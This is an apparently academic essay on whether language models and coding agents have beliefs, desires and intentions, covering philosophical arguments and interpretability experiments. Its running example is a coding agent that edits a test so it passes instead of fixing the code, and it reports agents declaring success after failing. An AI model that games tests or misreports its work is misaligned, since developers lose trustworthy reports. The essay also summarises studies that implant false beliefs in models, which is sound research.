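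People who think a mechanistic account rules out beliefs and goals usually say so briefly, for example by calling a chatbot "just spicy autocomplete". In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) collect such remarks and object to the word "just". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it is still worth a hundred dollars.

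They reject the longer version too. They argue that a sceptic who claims token prediction explains everything the model does has to decide whether "everything" includes understanding questions. Including it concedes that the model understands questions, and excluding it assumes the sceptic's conclusion. But the sceptic can avoid this choice by describing what the model does in neutral terms, as printing certain strings after certain other strings, and claiming that token prediction explains that. Read this way, premise 1 is fairly safe.

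Premise 3 is the weak one. A complete account of Fodor's nerves and muscles would presumably explain every sound he made on the phone to Arizona without mentioning a lecture. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that a mechanistic explanation makes an explanation by beliefs superfluous only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the mechanistic one is better. Anyone who thinks they compete in a language model must either say the same about people or explain why people are different. Churchland could say the same about people, since he expects neuroscience to replace talk of their beliefs too, but most people who call chatbots autocomplete would not.

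Cognitive scientists have long described the same system in several ways. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) uses the levels that David Marr distinguished in his work on vision. For example, human skin has a system whose purpose is to tell whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. It does this by comparing signals from warm and cold sensors, and particular nerves and brain regions carry out the comparison. All three descriptions are true, and none makes the others redundant. Marr's levels don't include beliefs, though, so they show only that a description in terms of beliefs could also be true, not that it is.

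One could describe a language model at a lower level than "it predicts the next token" by saying that it only multiplies numbers. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, think it is right to go beyond that description and call the model a token predictor, because its training objective concerned tokens. But someone who has a good reason to move to that higher-level description needs another reason not to go further and describe the model by its beliefs and goals.

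A system trained only to predict text may have learned to do other things as well. Some people argue that its training rules this out, but they repeat the redescription fallacy, and Grzankowski and colleagues use simple examples to show why the argument fails. A model can predict what follows "2 + 2 =" by doing the sum, and can complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by drawing the conclusion. It could also do either from memory, and the training objective doesn't determine which method it uses.

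The mechanistic explanation also has to be the better one, but in its general form, "It predicted the next token", it fits an agent that edits the test as well as one that repairs the function, so it doesn't help the programmer tell which to expect. Sceptics sometimes reply that their account does predict that models will fail when someone changes a familiar problem slightly. In an old riddle, a surgeon can't operate on a boy "because he is my son", although the boy's father has just died. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Language models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that token prediction doesn't predict this mistake. The prediction comes from a separate hypothesis, that the model matches surface patterns in this kind of problem, and that hypothesis may be true of riddles and false of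 arithmetic. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's.

An explanation from training does undercut talk of mental states in one case, when the evidence is what a model writes about itself. People often write about their feelings and wishes, so a model trained on human writing will produce such reports whether or not it has any feelings or wishes to report. Shevlin explains that this case differs from Marr's levels because here two causes of the same sentence compete. His example is a Claude model that Anthropic put in charge of a vending-machine business in its offices. The model claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods to customers. A model's statement that it wants something is therefore weak evidence that it does. But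 the case for saying that the coding agent wanted the test to pass rests on what it did to the file, not on what it wrote about its wishes.

### Shanahan's condition

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, made a better argument, which doesn't depend on premise 3. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she also asks BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. It would be natural to say that Bob and BOT both knew the answer.

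Shanahan separates the bare language model from the system that engineers build around it. The bare model contains information about which words tend to follow others. It may encode that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He illustrates the difference with the word "little", which is likely to come after "Twinkle, twinkle" even though the phrase states no fact that the model could know. An encyclopedia also contains knowledge, but people don't mean it literally when they say that Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi was.

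Shanahan thinks the whole of BOT is at least the kind of thing that could have beliefs, but that it doesn't have any. He holds that a belief about the shared world requires "the ability to update beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from that world". Bob can look at a map, ask someone who has been there, or change his mind after an argument, but BOT can't do any of these things.

Shanahan's argument is about what a mechanism is connected to, so it isn't answered by pointing out that brains also have a complete mechanistic description. A brain is connected to eyes and hands. The argument also allows for degrees of connection. Shanahan considered models that take in images, and worried that one might output "dog" because it had detected a kennel. He also considered a robot in which a language model proposed useful actions, such as finding a sponge, while a separate module used sensor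 data to judge which actions were possible. He thought a user might casually say that the robot knew there was a cup to hand, but that a wise engineer would hesitate to say it understood the situation.

Many readers took "Talking About Large Language Models" to mean that chatbots are nothing but token predictors and can't have beliefs. Shanahan (2024) rejects this reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He follows Wittgenstein in asking how people should use a word, and avoids claims about what a thing really is. When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word is sometimes inappropriate for them where it would be appropriate for a person. He thinks the word originally belongs to situations like one in which somebody wonders whether a pot is full of water, goes to look, and acts on what they find. A simple chatbot can't go and look,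 but he writes that the need for caution "gradually lessens" as a system gains vision, then the ability to fetch web pages or run code, then a body or an avatar.

The coding agents of 2026 are well up this ladder. An agent and a developer can each run a test to find out whether it passes, so both can check their statements against the same result. The invoice agent did something very close to looking into the pot when it reran the test before reporting a pass. If the test had still failed, the error message would have gone into its history, and the agent would probably have tried something else.

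The agent falls short in other ways. Shanahan's condition requires updating "appropriately", but the agents in the AppWorld runs usually declared success even when they had failed. What an agent finds out also stays in the session's history and doesn't change the weights, so the next session begins without it unless somebody has saved a note. Shanahan also sets human talk of belief against a background that no tool supplies, in which people share an evolutionary past and learned their language from one another while doing things together. Although that last difference seems a good reason to expect surprises from the agent, it seems a poor reason to deny that the agent believes the test passes.

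Critics can also ask why belief should require the ability to check claims against the world. Cappelen and Dever use the phrase "games of lack" for arguments that ChatGPT has no mind because it lacks something, such as the ability to update on evidence. Grzankowski and colleagues object similarly to arguments that a system has the wrong history or the wrong connections, arguing that cognitive science is too young for anyone to say confidently what a mental state requires. Both complaints are fair against some conditions, such as having a body, but Shanahan's condition is more plausible than most. If a system would keep producing the same sentence whatever happened in the world, a listener could learn nothing about the world from that sentence, and calling it a belief would defeat most of the word's purpose.

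Shanahan's later work is still cautious but not sceptical. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he co-wrote, finds little reason to take models seriously when they claim to be conscious, but allows that they are "surely more than" systems that stitch together remembered phrases.

### How much to grant

If no general argument rules out beliefs in AI systems, ascribing beliefs to them still needs a justification. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a position they call modest inflationism. They treat people's readiness to attribute beliefs and desires to chatbots as evidence that chatbots have them, and hold that this evidence stands until something defeats it. Someone who had corresponded with a pen-pal for a lifetime could conclude that the pen-pal had a mind without meeting them, and it would be arbitrary to withdraw that conclusion just because the pen-pal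 turned out to be a machine.

They then adopt Fodor's account of belief as one that a machine could satisfy. It requires an inner state with the right content and the right effects on behaviour. They argue that a system with such a state has something genuinely mental, which they call an F-belief, although human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion. Saying that a system has an F-belief is a stronger claim than saying it has what Chalmers calls a quasi-belief, which requires only behaviour that people can interpret. They are much more cautious about consciousness, which they think demands far more of a system.

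The second half of Grzankowski and colleagues' case is the stronger one. People's readiness to see minds is poor evidence, since people once saw anger in the sea, and some were taken in by ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves mention ELIZA as a case where further knowledge defeats the attribution. Researchers can look for an F-belief, by contrast, but until they find one, modest inflationism does little more than permit talk of beliefs.

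Cappelen and Dever go further and claim that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from what they regard as a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They then assume that a system with some mental states must have others, and conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions. They don't accept that odd mistakes count against this. A small child may give an irrelevant answer to a question, or burst into tears because of an imaginary friend, and nobody concludes that the child has no mind.

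They are right about the mistakes, but their assumption that mental states occur together is doubtful for these systems. Coding agents can write difficult code and still misreport whether it works. Abilities that occur together in people may occur separately in a machine, so observing one is poor evidence of the others. The first step is also open to question, because callers who say that an automated phone menu "understood" them may not have observed any understanding.

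### When the model plays a part

Another argument for denying beliefs to language models is about role-play rather than tokens. An actor playing Macbeth says that he sees a dagger but doesn't believe that he does. Perhaps a language model is likewise playing a helpful assistant, and any beliefs its words express are the assistant's rather than the model's.

The idea of describing chatbots as playing roles comes largely from Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), who wanted to use words like "belief" and "goal" for chatbots without mistaking them for people. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, they warn that the comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor in a play has studied one character beforehand. A language model begins with a range of characters that would fit the conversation so far and narrows that range as the conversation goes on, more like a performer in improvised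 theatre. They offer role-play as a way of talking about models and don't claim that models have no mental states. Shevlin uses the name "mere roleplay" for the stronger view that models have none.

Shevlin's main objection is that role play needs a player. Audiences can predict an improvised character because a real person is working out what such a character would do. If nobody is behind the assistant, its predictability needs another explanation. One candidate is that its character arises like the picture in a surrealist parlour game, where each player adds to a drawing while seeing only a fragment of what came before, and the result can be striking even though nobody intended it. Shevlin thinks this fits early models well, since they drifted between voices, but not current assistants, which keep a steady character while they search the web, take in new information and work with other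 agents.

The philosopher Keith Frankish has proposed that a chatbot is a player with very narrow interests, playing a "chat game" in which the aim is to produce suitable replies. When the model says "Burundi is south of Rwanda", it is making a move in the game, not a sincere assertion, so it can have a goal without believing what it says. This gives Shevlin the player he needs while assuming little about it, and it suits a chatbot. It is less helpful for a coding agent, because the game would have to include editing files and getting tests to pass, and wanting to do well at that game is hard to distinguish from wanting the tests to pass.

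The comparison with theatre is also limited because an agent playing a programmer changes real files, whereas an actor playing a burglar steals nothing. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan accepts that in some narrow contexts role play differs little from the real thing. He regards a chatbot's claim that it wants to avoid being shut down as mere role play, though he can imagine the difference shrinking if agents had longer lives and lasting memories.

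Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested how far language models take on the beliefs of characters they play. They had models play historical characters such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the network's activations, and set its scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They measured how far a character's false beliefs moved up this scale when the model played the character. They also wrote a false claim into the model's part of a conversation, challenged the claim, and counted how often the model maintained it.

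A written instruction made the larger of the two main models identify itself as the character every time, but it had little effect on the probe's readings. Training this model on 300 answers in character raised the probe's reading for the false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended those beliefs in 14% of tests. A more thorough method, which trained it on a written account of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself, raised the reading by 0.124, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time. The largest shift, 0.28, came in a model that had been trained into general misbehaviour and wasn't playing a historical figure.

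The model that plays Darwin on instruction does seem to be acting. It still registers that the aether claim is false while the character asserts it, and when challenged after light training, it usually gives the claim up. Saying that the model believes in the aether would predict its response to challenges badly after light training, but fairly well after deeper training. The extent to which a language model is only playing a part therefore depends on how it came to play that part, and companies train the helpful assistant into their models far more thoroughly than anyone trains in a Darwin character. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may respond to something related to truth rather than truth itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, and they use "belief" as shorthand for the probe's readings together with the model's behaviour.

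### What would have the belief

The argument about role play turns on whose beliefs they are, and with language models there are several candidates. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his reasons at length:

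- The model itself, in the sense of its weights, is a set of numbers, and numbers do nothing until a machine runs them.
- A particular machine won't do either, because the company serves many users on each one and may move a conversation between machines without anybody noticing.
- A "virtual instance", meaning one running copy of the model spread over several machines, comes closer. But a company can also switch models halfway through, and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner.
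- What remains is a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the history of the conversation from the one before.

Congdon objects that a single instruction can turn the helpful assistant into a villain with the opposite opinions, or make it stop conversing and behave like a Python interpreter. The conversation history continues, but little remains of the original conversational partner. He also points out that some systems use different parts of the network for every token, so he would not treat anything longer than the production of one token as a single subject. That goes too far, since nothing could hold a belief and act on it in that time. His villain example is harder to answer, because it suggests that a thread can lose its quasi-beliefs and acquire others, and that a user used to the first set will then predict its behavior badly.

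The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks it is an illusion that a user is talking to one lasting partner, because a data centre in Vancouver may produce one reply and a data centre in Virginia the next. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that two running copies of the same model are exact duplicates, so a handover between them is not like one between two doctors who share a patient's notes. They also argue that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place, since they believe it exists in the conversation itself, as a pattern that user and model keep up together. In their view, the character has beliefs if ascribing them is the best way to predict how the conversation will go.

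Keeling and Street assume Dennett's view of real patterns for the sake of argument, and their example of a Dungeons & Dragons game shows how demanding that view is. Two friends play, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. Ascribing beliefs to the queen and the bard predicts the game quite well, but Keeling and Street deny that these characters have minds, because the minds of the two players explain the game more simply. They argue that chatbots are different, but the Darwin experiment suggests that a character the model plays on instruction may be like the queen and the bard, since what the network registers as true predicts when the character will back down.

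The coding agent's belief that the test expects 100 is best attributed to the session. The weights contain nothing about this invoice, and if the harness sent the history to a different model halfway through, the new model could carry on from the same information. The agent's tendency to edit tests is best attributed to the weights, since it recurs across sessions and would probably change if somebody swapped the model. So "this agent believes the test expects 100" describes one job, while "this agent cares more about passing tests than about working code" describes every job the model does. A programmer who confuses the two may try to get rid of a bad habit by opening a new session, but the habit will remain because the weights are the same.

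*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents, such as the inhabitants of the simulated village Smallville, that store beliefs and desires and call on a language model to form a plan from them. If such a belief is a stored sentence that the program feeds back to the model, then a state with the right content helps cause the agent's behavior, and that state is inside the agent but outside the network. Someone who accepts Fodor's account of belief would still want to know whether the network uses the sentence as a believer would.

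### Belief by degrees

Shevlin sorts the positions by two questions, whether AI systems have mental states and whether it is appropriate to talk as if they did. People who regard AI systems as mindless machines answer no to both. Those who hold the mere-roleplay view answer no to the first and yes to the second. He prefers to treat language models as minimal cognitive agents, to which people can ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions literally but within limits.

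He reaches this conclusion by separating mental words according to how much they imply about the underlying mechanism. Some people report that they can't form mental images, yet they do well at working out how an object would look if it were rotated. We say that they solve the problem without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery, because "imagery" implies a particular way of solving it. "Nausea" and "pain" are similarly tied to particular bodily systems, and a description of the mechanism can show that such words don't apply. "Belief" and "desire" imply much less. If explorers met aliens with cities and art but a wholly foreign biology, they might never find anything like human hunger or sadness in them, but they could hardly make sense of the cities without supposing that the aliens had beliefs and desires.

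Shevlin also drops the assumption that a state either is or isn't a belief. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a family member, but often don't ask where the real person has gone. Some philosophers place such a delusion halfway between belief and imagination. States can be more or less like a typical belief in several respects, including how they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other beliefs, and how much emotion goes with them. A chess computer's "beliefs" apply only to chess, whereas a language model's cover nearly everything people write about, and the model can combine them.

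A graded answer suits the coding agent well. Its belief that the test passes responds to evidence and guides what it does next, but lasts only for a session and, as far as anyone knows, comes with no feeling. However, a graded answer can be too vague to be wrong, so it is useful only when the speaker says in which respects the agent's state is like a belief. A developer learns very little from hearing that the agent "has something belief-like", but she knows what to expect if she hears that it will notice if the test breaks and will have forgotten by tomorrow.

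The next-token argument fails as a general proof, but two narrower versions hold up. The first, Shanahan's, is that a bare model, or a chatbot that can't check anything, is a poor candidate for beliefs about the world because it is cut off from the world. The second depends on the details of the mechanism, as with the harness that prints "All tests pass" by a fixed rule. If engineers found that an equally simple circuit accounted for all of the invoice agent's edits, that would count heavily against saying that it wanted the test to pass. Knowing that the network predicts tokens doesn't show that such a circuit exists.

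## Looking for beliefs and goals inside the network

Representationalism is the view that a system believes or wants something only if a state inside it carries the content of that belief or desire and helps to cause what it does. A representationalist can deny that Block's lookup table has beliefs, because nothing inside the table works like a belief. Engineers can search a language model for the states this view requires, because they can record every activation, change any of them and run the model again, which nobody can do with a human brain.

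### Fodor's three conditions

Fodor's version of the view sets three conditions, which Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, list in their discussion of language models:

1. The state is semantically evaluable, which means that the world can match its content or fail to. A belief can be true or false, and a desire can be satisfied or not.
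2. The state has causal powers.
3. The generalisations of folk psychology are largely true of it. For example, a system that desires something tends to act in ways that would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true.

In the invoice case, the code comment "this test expects 100" has content, but if nothing reads it, it causes nothing and fails the second condition. The third condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a state in the network registers the failing test and triggers one fixed edit to the test file. That state has content and an effect. But if the file were read-only, the state wouldn't lead the agent to try something else, as a desire for the test to pass would.

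### An argument that networks have no beliefs

In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that one type of neural network has no states of the kind Fodor described. They also argued that if human minds are networks of this type, people have no beliefs. Egan (1995) sets out their argument and replies to it in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*.

Folk psychology treats beliefs and desires as separate items, a feature Ramsey, Stich and Garon called propositional modularity. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten that he unplugged the phone but nothing else. Alice wants to send some e-mails and also wants to talk to her research assistant. Either desire could be her reason for going to the office, but it still makes sense to say that today she went because of the e-mails.

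In a distributed network, the information that dogs have fur is scattered over many units and weights, and each of these also carries information about many other things. In Egan's reconstruction, the argument runs:

1. No separate, identifiable part of such a network represents any particular proposition.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition can't cause anything the network does.
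3. Folk psychology implies that particular beliefs do cause particular actions.
4. So if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, folk psychology is false.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that beliefs would then turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Churchland had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. The "if" in step 4 matters much less for language models, which are distributed networks, than for people, since nobody knows whether human minds work this way.

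Egan replies that step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because a state can be spread out and still be a cause. The gene for sickle-cell anaemia, for example, has a distinct effect on the body, although its chemical structures may have no distinct role in biochemistry. She also points out that beliefs aren't as separate as the argument assumes. If Henry has forgotten that he unplugged the phone, he has also forgotten that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. In her view, folk psychology treats beliefs as inner causes of behaviour and leaves open how the brain, or anything else, realises them.

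She is right about step 2, but her reply shows only that scattered representations could be causes. Experiments are needed to determine whether they are causes in a particular network.

### Reading a network and changing it

The usual experiment starts with a probe, the kind of classifier that Sturgeon and colleagues used on the model playing Darwin. To train one, researchers go through these steps:

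1. They run many inputs through the network and save the activations at one layer.
2. They label each set of activations with the fact they are looking for, such as whether the sentence that produced it was true.
3. They train the classifier to predict the label from the activations alone, without seeing the input.
4. They test it on activations that it has never seen.

In the simplest kind, the probe calculates

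P(yes | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To get w·h, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. The list w defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further h lies along it, the more strongly the probe's output indicates yes.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to produce legal moves. Using probes on its activations, the researchers could predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of only 1.7%. The model did equally well on a quarter of possible games that the researchers had left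 out of its training, so it hadn't just memorised games.

An accurate probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information. The activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe, which has learned from labelled boards, might be working out the position for itself. To rule this out, researchers change the activations:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets how far the activations move along the probe's direction. In the Othello experiment, the researchers changed the activations to alter a square's recorded state, then let the rest of the network run. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, and included moves that the real position didn't allow. So the model had been using the board that the probe found.

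This result bears on Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument, whose first step is true of today's networks if a "part" has to be a single unit. Networks represent more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition, so one unit often responds to several unrelated things. But a direction that runs across many units can still carry one piece of information, and researchers can change that piece without rewriting everything else. The second step is false in Othello-GPT, at least, because a representation spread across many units causes the network's choice of move. However, Othello-GPT is a small model trained on a simple game, and other researchers have found that it also relies on a collection of local rules.

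Tsvetkov, in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, a draft, argues that such results still don't amount to finding a proposition. A network may hold the concept of a square and the concept of black without joining them into "this square is black", and the probe may do the joining. The best evidence of joining comes from work by Feng and colleagues on sentences like "Bob lives in Peru" and "Alice lives in Laos". They found that the activations for each word contain a component for the word plus a tag that says which words go together:

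Bob = f(Bob) + tag₁, Peru = f(Peru) + tag₁
Alice = f(Alice) + tag₂, Laos = f(Laos) + tag₂

A probe can recover who lives where by comparing the tags. Tsvetkov likens sharing a tag to giving two files the same folder label, which doesn't merge them into one file. The sums also have no component for "lives in", so the tags alone wouldn't show whether Bob lives in Peru or fled it.

The missing relation is a real gap, but requiring a single merged state seems too strict, for much the same reason Egan gave. If swapping the tags makes a model answer that Bob lives in Laos, then the tagged pair functions as a belief about where Bob lives, even though its two halves are in different places.

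### Looking for truth

Believing something means taking it to be true, so researchers have also looked for a general marker of truth in language models. They train a probe on the model's activations for statements labelled true, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", or false, such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary". An early probe, by Azaria and Mitchell in 2023, did well on the kind of statement it was trained on.

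Levinstein and Herrmann then found that Azaria and Mitchell's method, which trained a classifier only on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not". This meant the classifier wasn't detecting truth. It might have been detecting something like whether the words in a sentence usually go together, as they do in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

Later work has overcome much of this difficulty. As Friedman and Duede report, Marks and Tegmark found that sufficiently large models separate true from false statements along a direction that carries over between sets of statements. They also found that pushing activations along this direction changes whether the model treats a statement as true. Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one whose meaning reverses when a statement is negated. That would explain the earlier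 failure, since a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two.

Herrmann and Levinstein went on to propose four standards that a state inside a language model should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

- Accuracy: the states should mostly be true, at least on subjects where we would expect the system to know the answer.
- Coherence: they should fit together, so that the model doesn't accept both a statement and its denial.
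- Uniformity: the same kind of state should do the job in every subject, from geography to cookery.
- Use: the states should guide what the system does.

These standards make Fodor's conditions easier to test. The use standard is a version of his requirement of causal powers, and coherence is part of what it takes for folk psychology to be true of a state. Friedman and Duede count the trouble with negation as a failure of accuracy, though it looks at least as much like a failure of coherence. They think the later results support accuracy and uniformity, and note that Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on use unclear. As in the Darwin experiment, a probe might also track something related to truth, such as what experts accept or what sounds reasonable.

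### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested several of these standards together by trying to make a model believe 24 false claims of four kinds. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, so the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. Some were about earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were egregiously false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

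They tried three methods of implanting these facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The first was a written instruction, the most effective of 20 that another model wrote. The second directly edited the weights that store the fact. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 machine-written documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

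The tests went beyond asking the model to repeat the claim. For the false claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. To put the model under pressure, they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should say what it really believed, asked it to find the mistakes in a text that assumed the claim was true, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

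Direct edits to the weights did badly throughout. When a written instruction supplied the false fact, the model used it even in loosely related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Facts implanted with documents generally survived the challenges, unless they were egregiously false. Slocum and colleagues also had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for up to 1,200 tokens about whether its beliefs were consistent, but it rarely gave up the implanted facts. In one case, it recalled that the common advice is 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

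The egregious facts produced the oddest results. A model trained on documents about inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. A person who did this would seem to have learned the law for an exam without believing it. Neither "it believes the law" nor "it doesn't" predicts both results.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the model's internal representations with a standard truth probe, trained on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. The probe classified most of the implanted facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false, both when the facts were implanted with documents and when they were given in an instruction. But the model often dropped the instructed facts under pressure, so a programmer who relied on this probe alone would have wrongly expected the model to maintain them.

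A stricter probe did better. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 to see whether it could classify the last. It identified most of the false facts. Among those implanted with documents, it missed all the ones about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. But the probe's ability to tell false facts apart from ordinary knowledge doesn't show that the model disbelieves them. The probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems, and the machine-written documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

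### A model that believes what it is told

Each new set of false facts requires writing new documents and training a model again, which is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that would believe any fact placed between special markers in its instructions. They generated about 10,000 false facts and several hundred documents for each, and trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the documents, each preceded by the matching fact. Then they gave the model facts it had never seen.

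An answer counted as belief only if it acted on the fact without citing the instructions as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such answers rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Part of the improvement may come from the new model leaving out the source. In the harder tests, the original model scored near zero because it almost always cited the source of any fact it used. The new model also gave in more easily under pressure than models trained on a single fact.

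Sutradhar and Roger therefore also measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle of the network. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely. When the original model processed a false fact, these words appeared far more than they did without one. In the trained model, they appeared no more than for a true fact. This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally marking the fact as false while answering as if it were true. The model instructed to play Darwin did seem to do that.

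The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without citing it. Scores rose again on several tests. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their measure of belief harder to trust, because they had trained the model on something close to it.

### Desires and intentions

Researchers have done much less to find desires than beliefs. The clearest candidate is a "refusal direction" in chat models. When Arditi and colleagues changed activations along this direction, the models switched between refusing requests and complying with them. Tsvetkov notes that the direction could be interpreted as a desire not to help, but that it may also represent other things. Later studies found several independent directions that lead to refusal, some of which seem to correspond to different reasons for refusing, such as following a policy or being a responsible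 assistant.

These experiments show that the direction causes refusals, so it meets Fodor's second condition, but they don't show that it meets the third. A desire not to help would combine with the model's beliefs. For example, if the model believed that an open refusal would only lead the user to rephrase the request, it might give a vague answer instead. The experiments would have the same results if the direction were simply a switch that turns refusals on and off.

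Work on intentions has gone into more detail. Anthropic's researchers traced how one of the Claude models writes rhyming verse, and found that it activates possible rhyme words before it writes the line that leads up to them. Williams, whose study Friedman and Duede discuss, compared states like these with the features of human intentions. The model's states help bring about what they represent, can concern words at least ten tokens ahead, and can have abstract content. But they seem to lack commitment, because "cat" still influences how the model writes the line when it has settled on "hat" as its rhyme.

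Friedman and Duede don't think that settles the matter, because people also have backup plans that influence what they do. For example, someone who intends to catch a train may choose a route that passes the bus station. Friedman and Duede are right that one stray influence doesn't rule out an intention. A greater limitation is that ten tokens is a very short span, while the coding agent's supposed desire for a passing test has to last through hours of work and many calls to the model.

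Some accounts of desire require more than Fodor's. Cappelen and Dever use a list of eight marks of desire, and a system needs to meet enough of them. The marks include taking pleasure in getting the desired thing, tending to think it good, and paying attention to information that bears on it. Nobody would know where to look for the pleasure, but an engineer could test the attention by checking whether a coding agent picks up a line about a failing test in a long log more reliably than an equally important line about something else.

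### Chalmers's log of thoughts

Chalmers has proposed a research programme called propositional interpretability, which aims to identify whole propositional attitudes in a network. Most current work finds only concepts. An engineer who knows only that a network is processing "harm" and "humans" can't tell whether it expects harm to humans, wants it or wants to avoid it, and would respond very differently to each.

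The aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of what a system believes and wants. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning the game and a judgement, held with a confidence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. Researchers would read active attitudes like these from the network's activations, and standing beliefs, such as the location of the Golden Gate Bridge, from its weights. For the invoice agent, a reliable log would show directly which of the possible beliefs and desires led to the edit.

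Tsvetkov doubts that researchers can produce such a log. Directions overlap in superposition, so one state of the network may point partly towards many attitudes at once. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, help with single concepts, but they don't show how the concepts fit together or whether the result is a belief or a desire. The log could also become endless, because a network that believes a move will win is presumably ready to agree to "the move will win or the moon is made of cheese" and any number of similar statements.

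The endless list is the less serious problem. People also have endless trivial beliefs that nobody includes in an explanation, and a useful log could likewise leave out anything that doesn't affect what the system does. Tsvetkov replies that small influences may add up, and that a log limited to active thoughts would miss a stereotype stored in the weights that affects every answer. That is a good reason not to treat a short log as complete, but an engineer who wants to know why the agent edited a test doesn't need a complete account. Ambiguity between attitudes is more serious, because a log that didn't distinguish "the test will fail" from "I want the test to fail" would be worse than no log.

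### Representations without a settled agent

Goldstein and Levinstein think language models clearly have internal representations of the world. Besides the Othello board, they cite evidence that the Llama 2 models place cities and landmarks in an internal arrangement that matches real geography. They also cite evidence that a small network trained on a kind of clock arithmetic first memorised answers and then learned a general method. They consider it an open question whether language models also have stable dispositions to act, which beliefs and desires require.

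Their main worry is that a small change in wording can change what a model does, and a state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another hardly counts as a belief. They suggest two possible answers. Each session might be a separate agent with its own goals, so the agent playing chess today would have no goals related to the poetry written yesterday. Or all the sessions might serve one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model might sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

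Both answers can be tested on coding agents. If every session is a separate agent, its behaviour should at least be consistent within the session. If the agents want to please the user, telling an agent that the user checks the tests by hand should reduce test tampering across many tasks. Without such checks, the second answer can fit any result, since someone can always describe an odd reply as an attempt to please.

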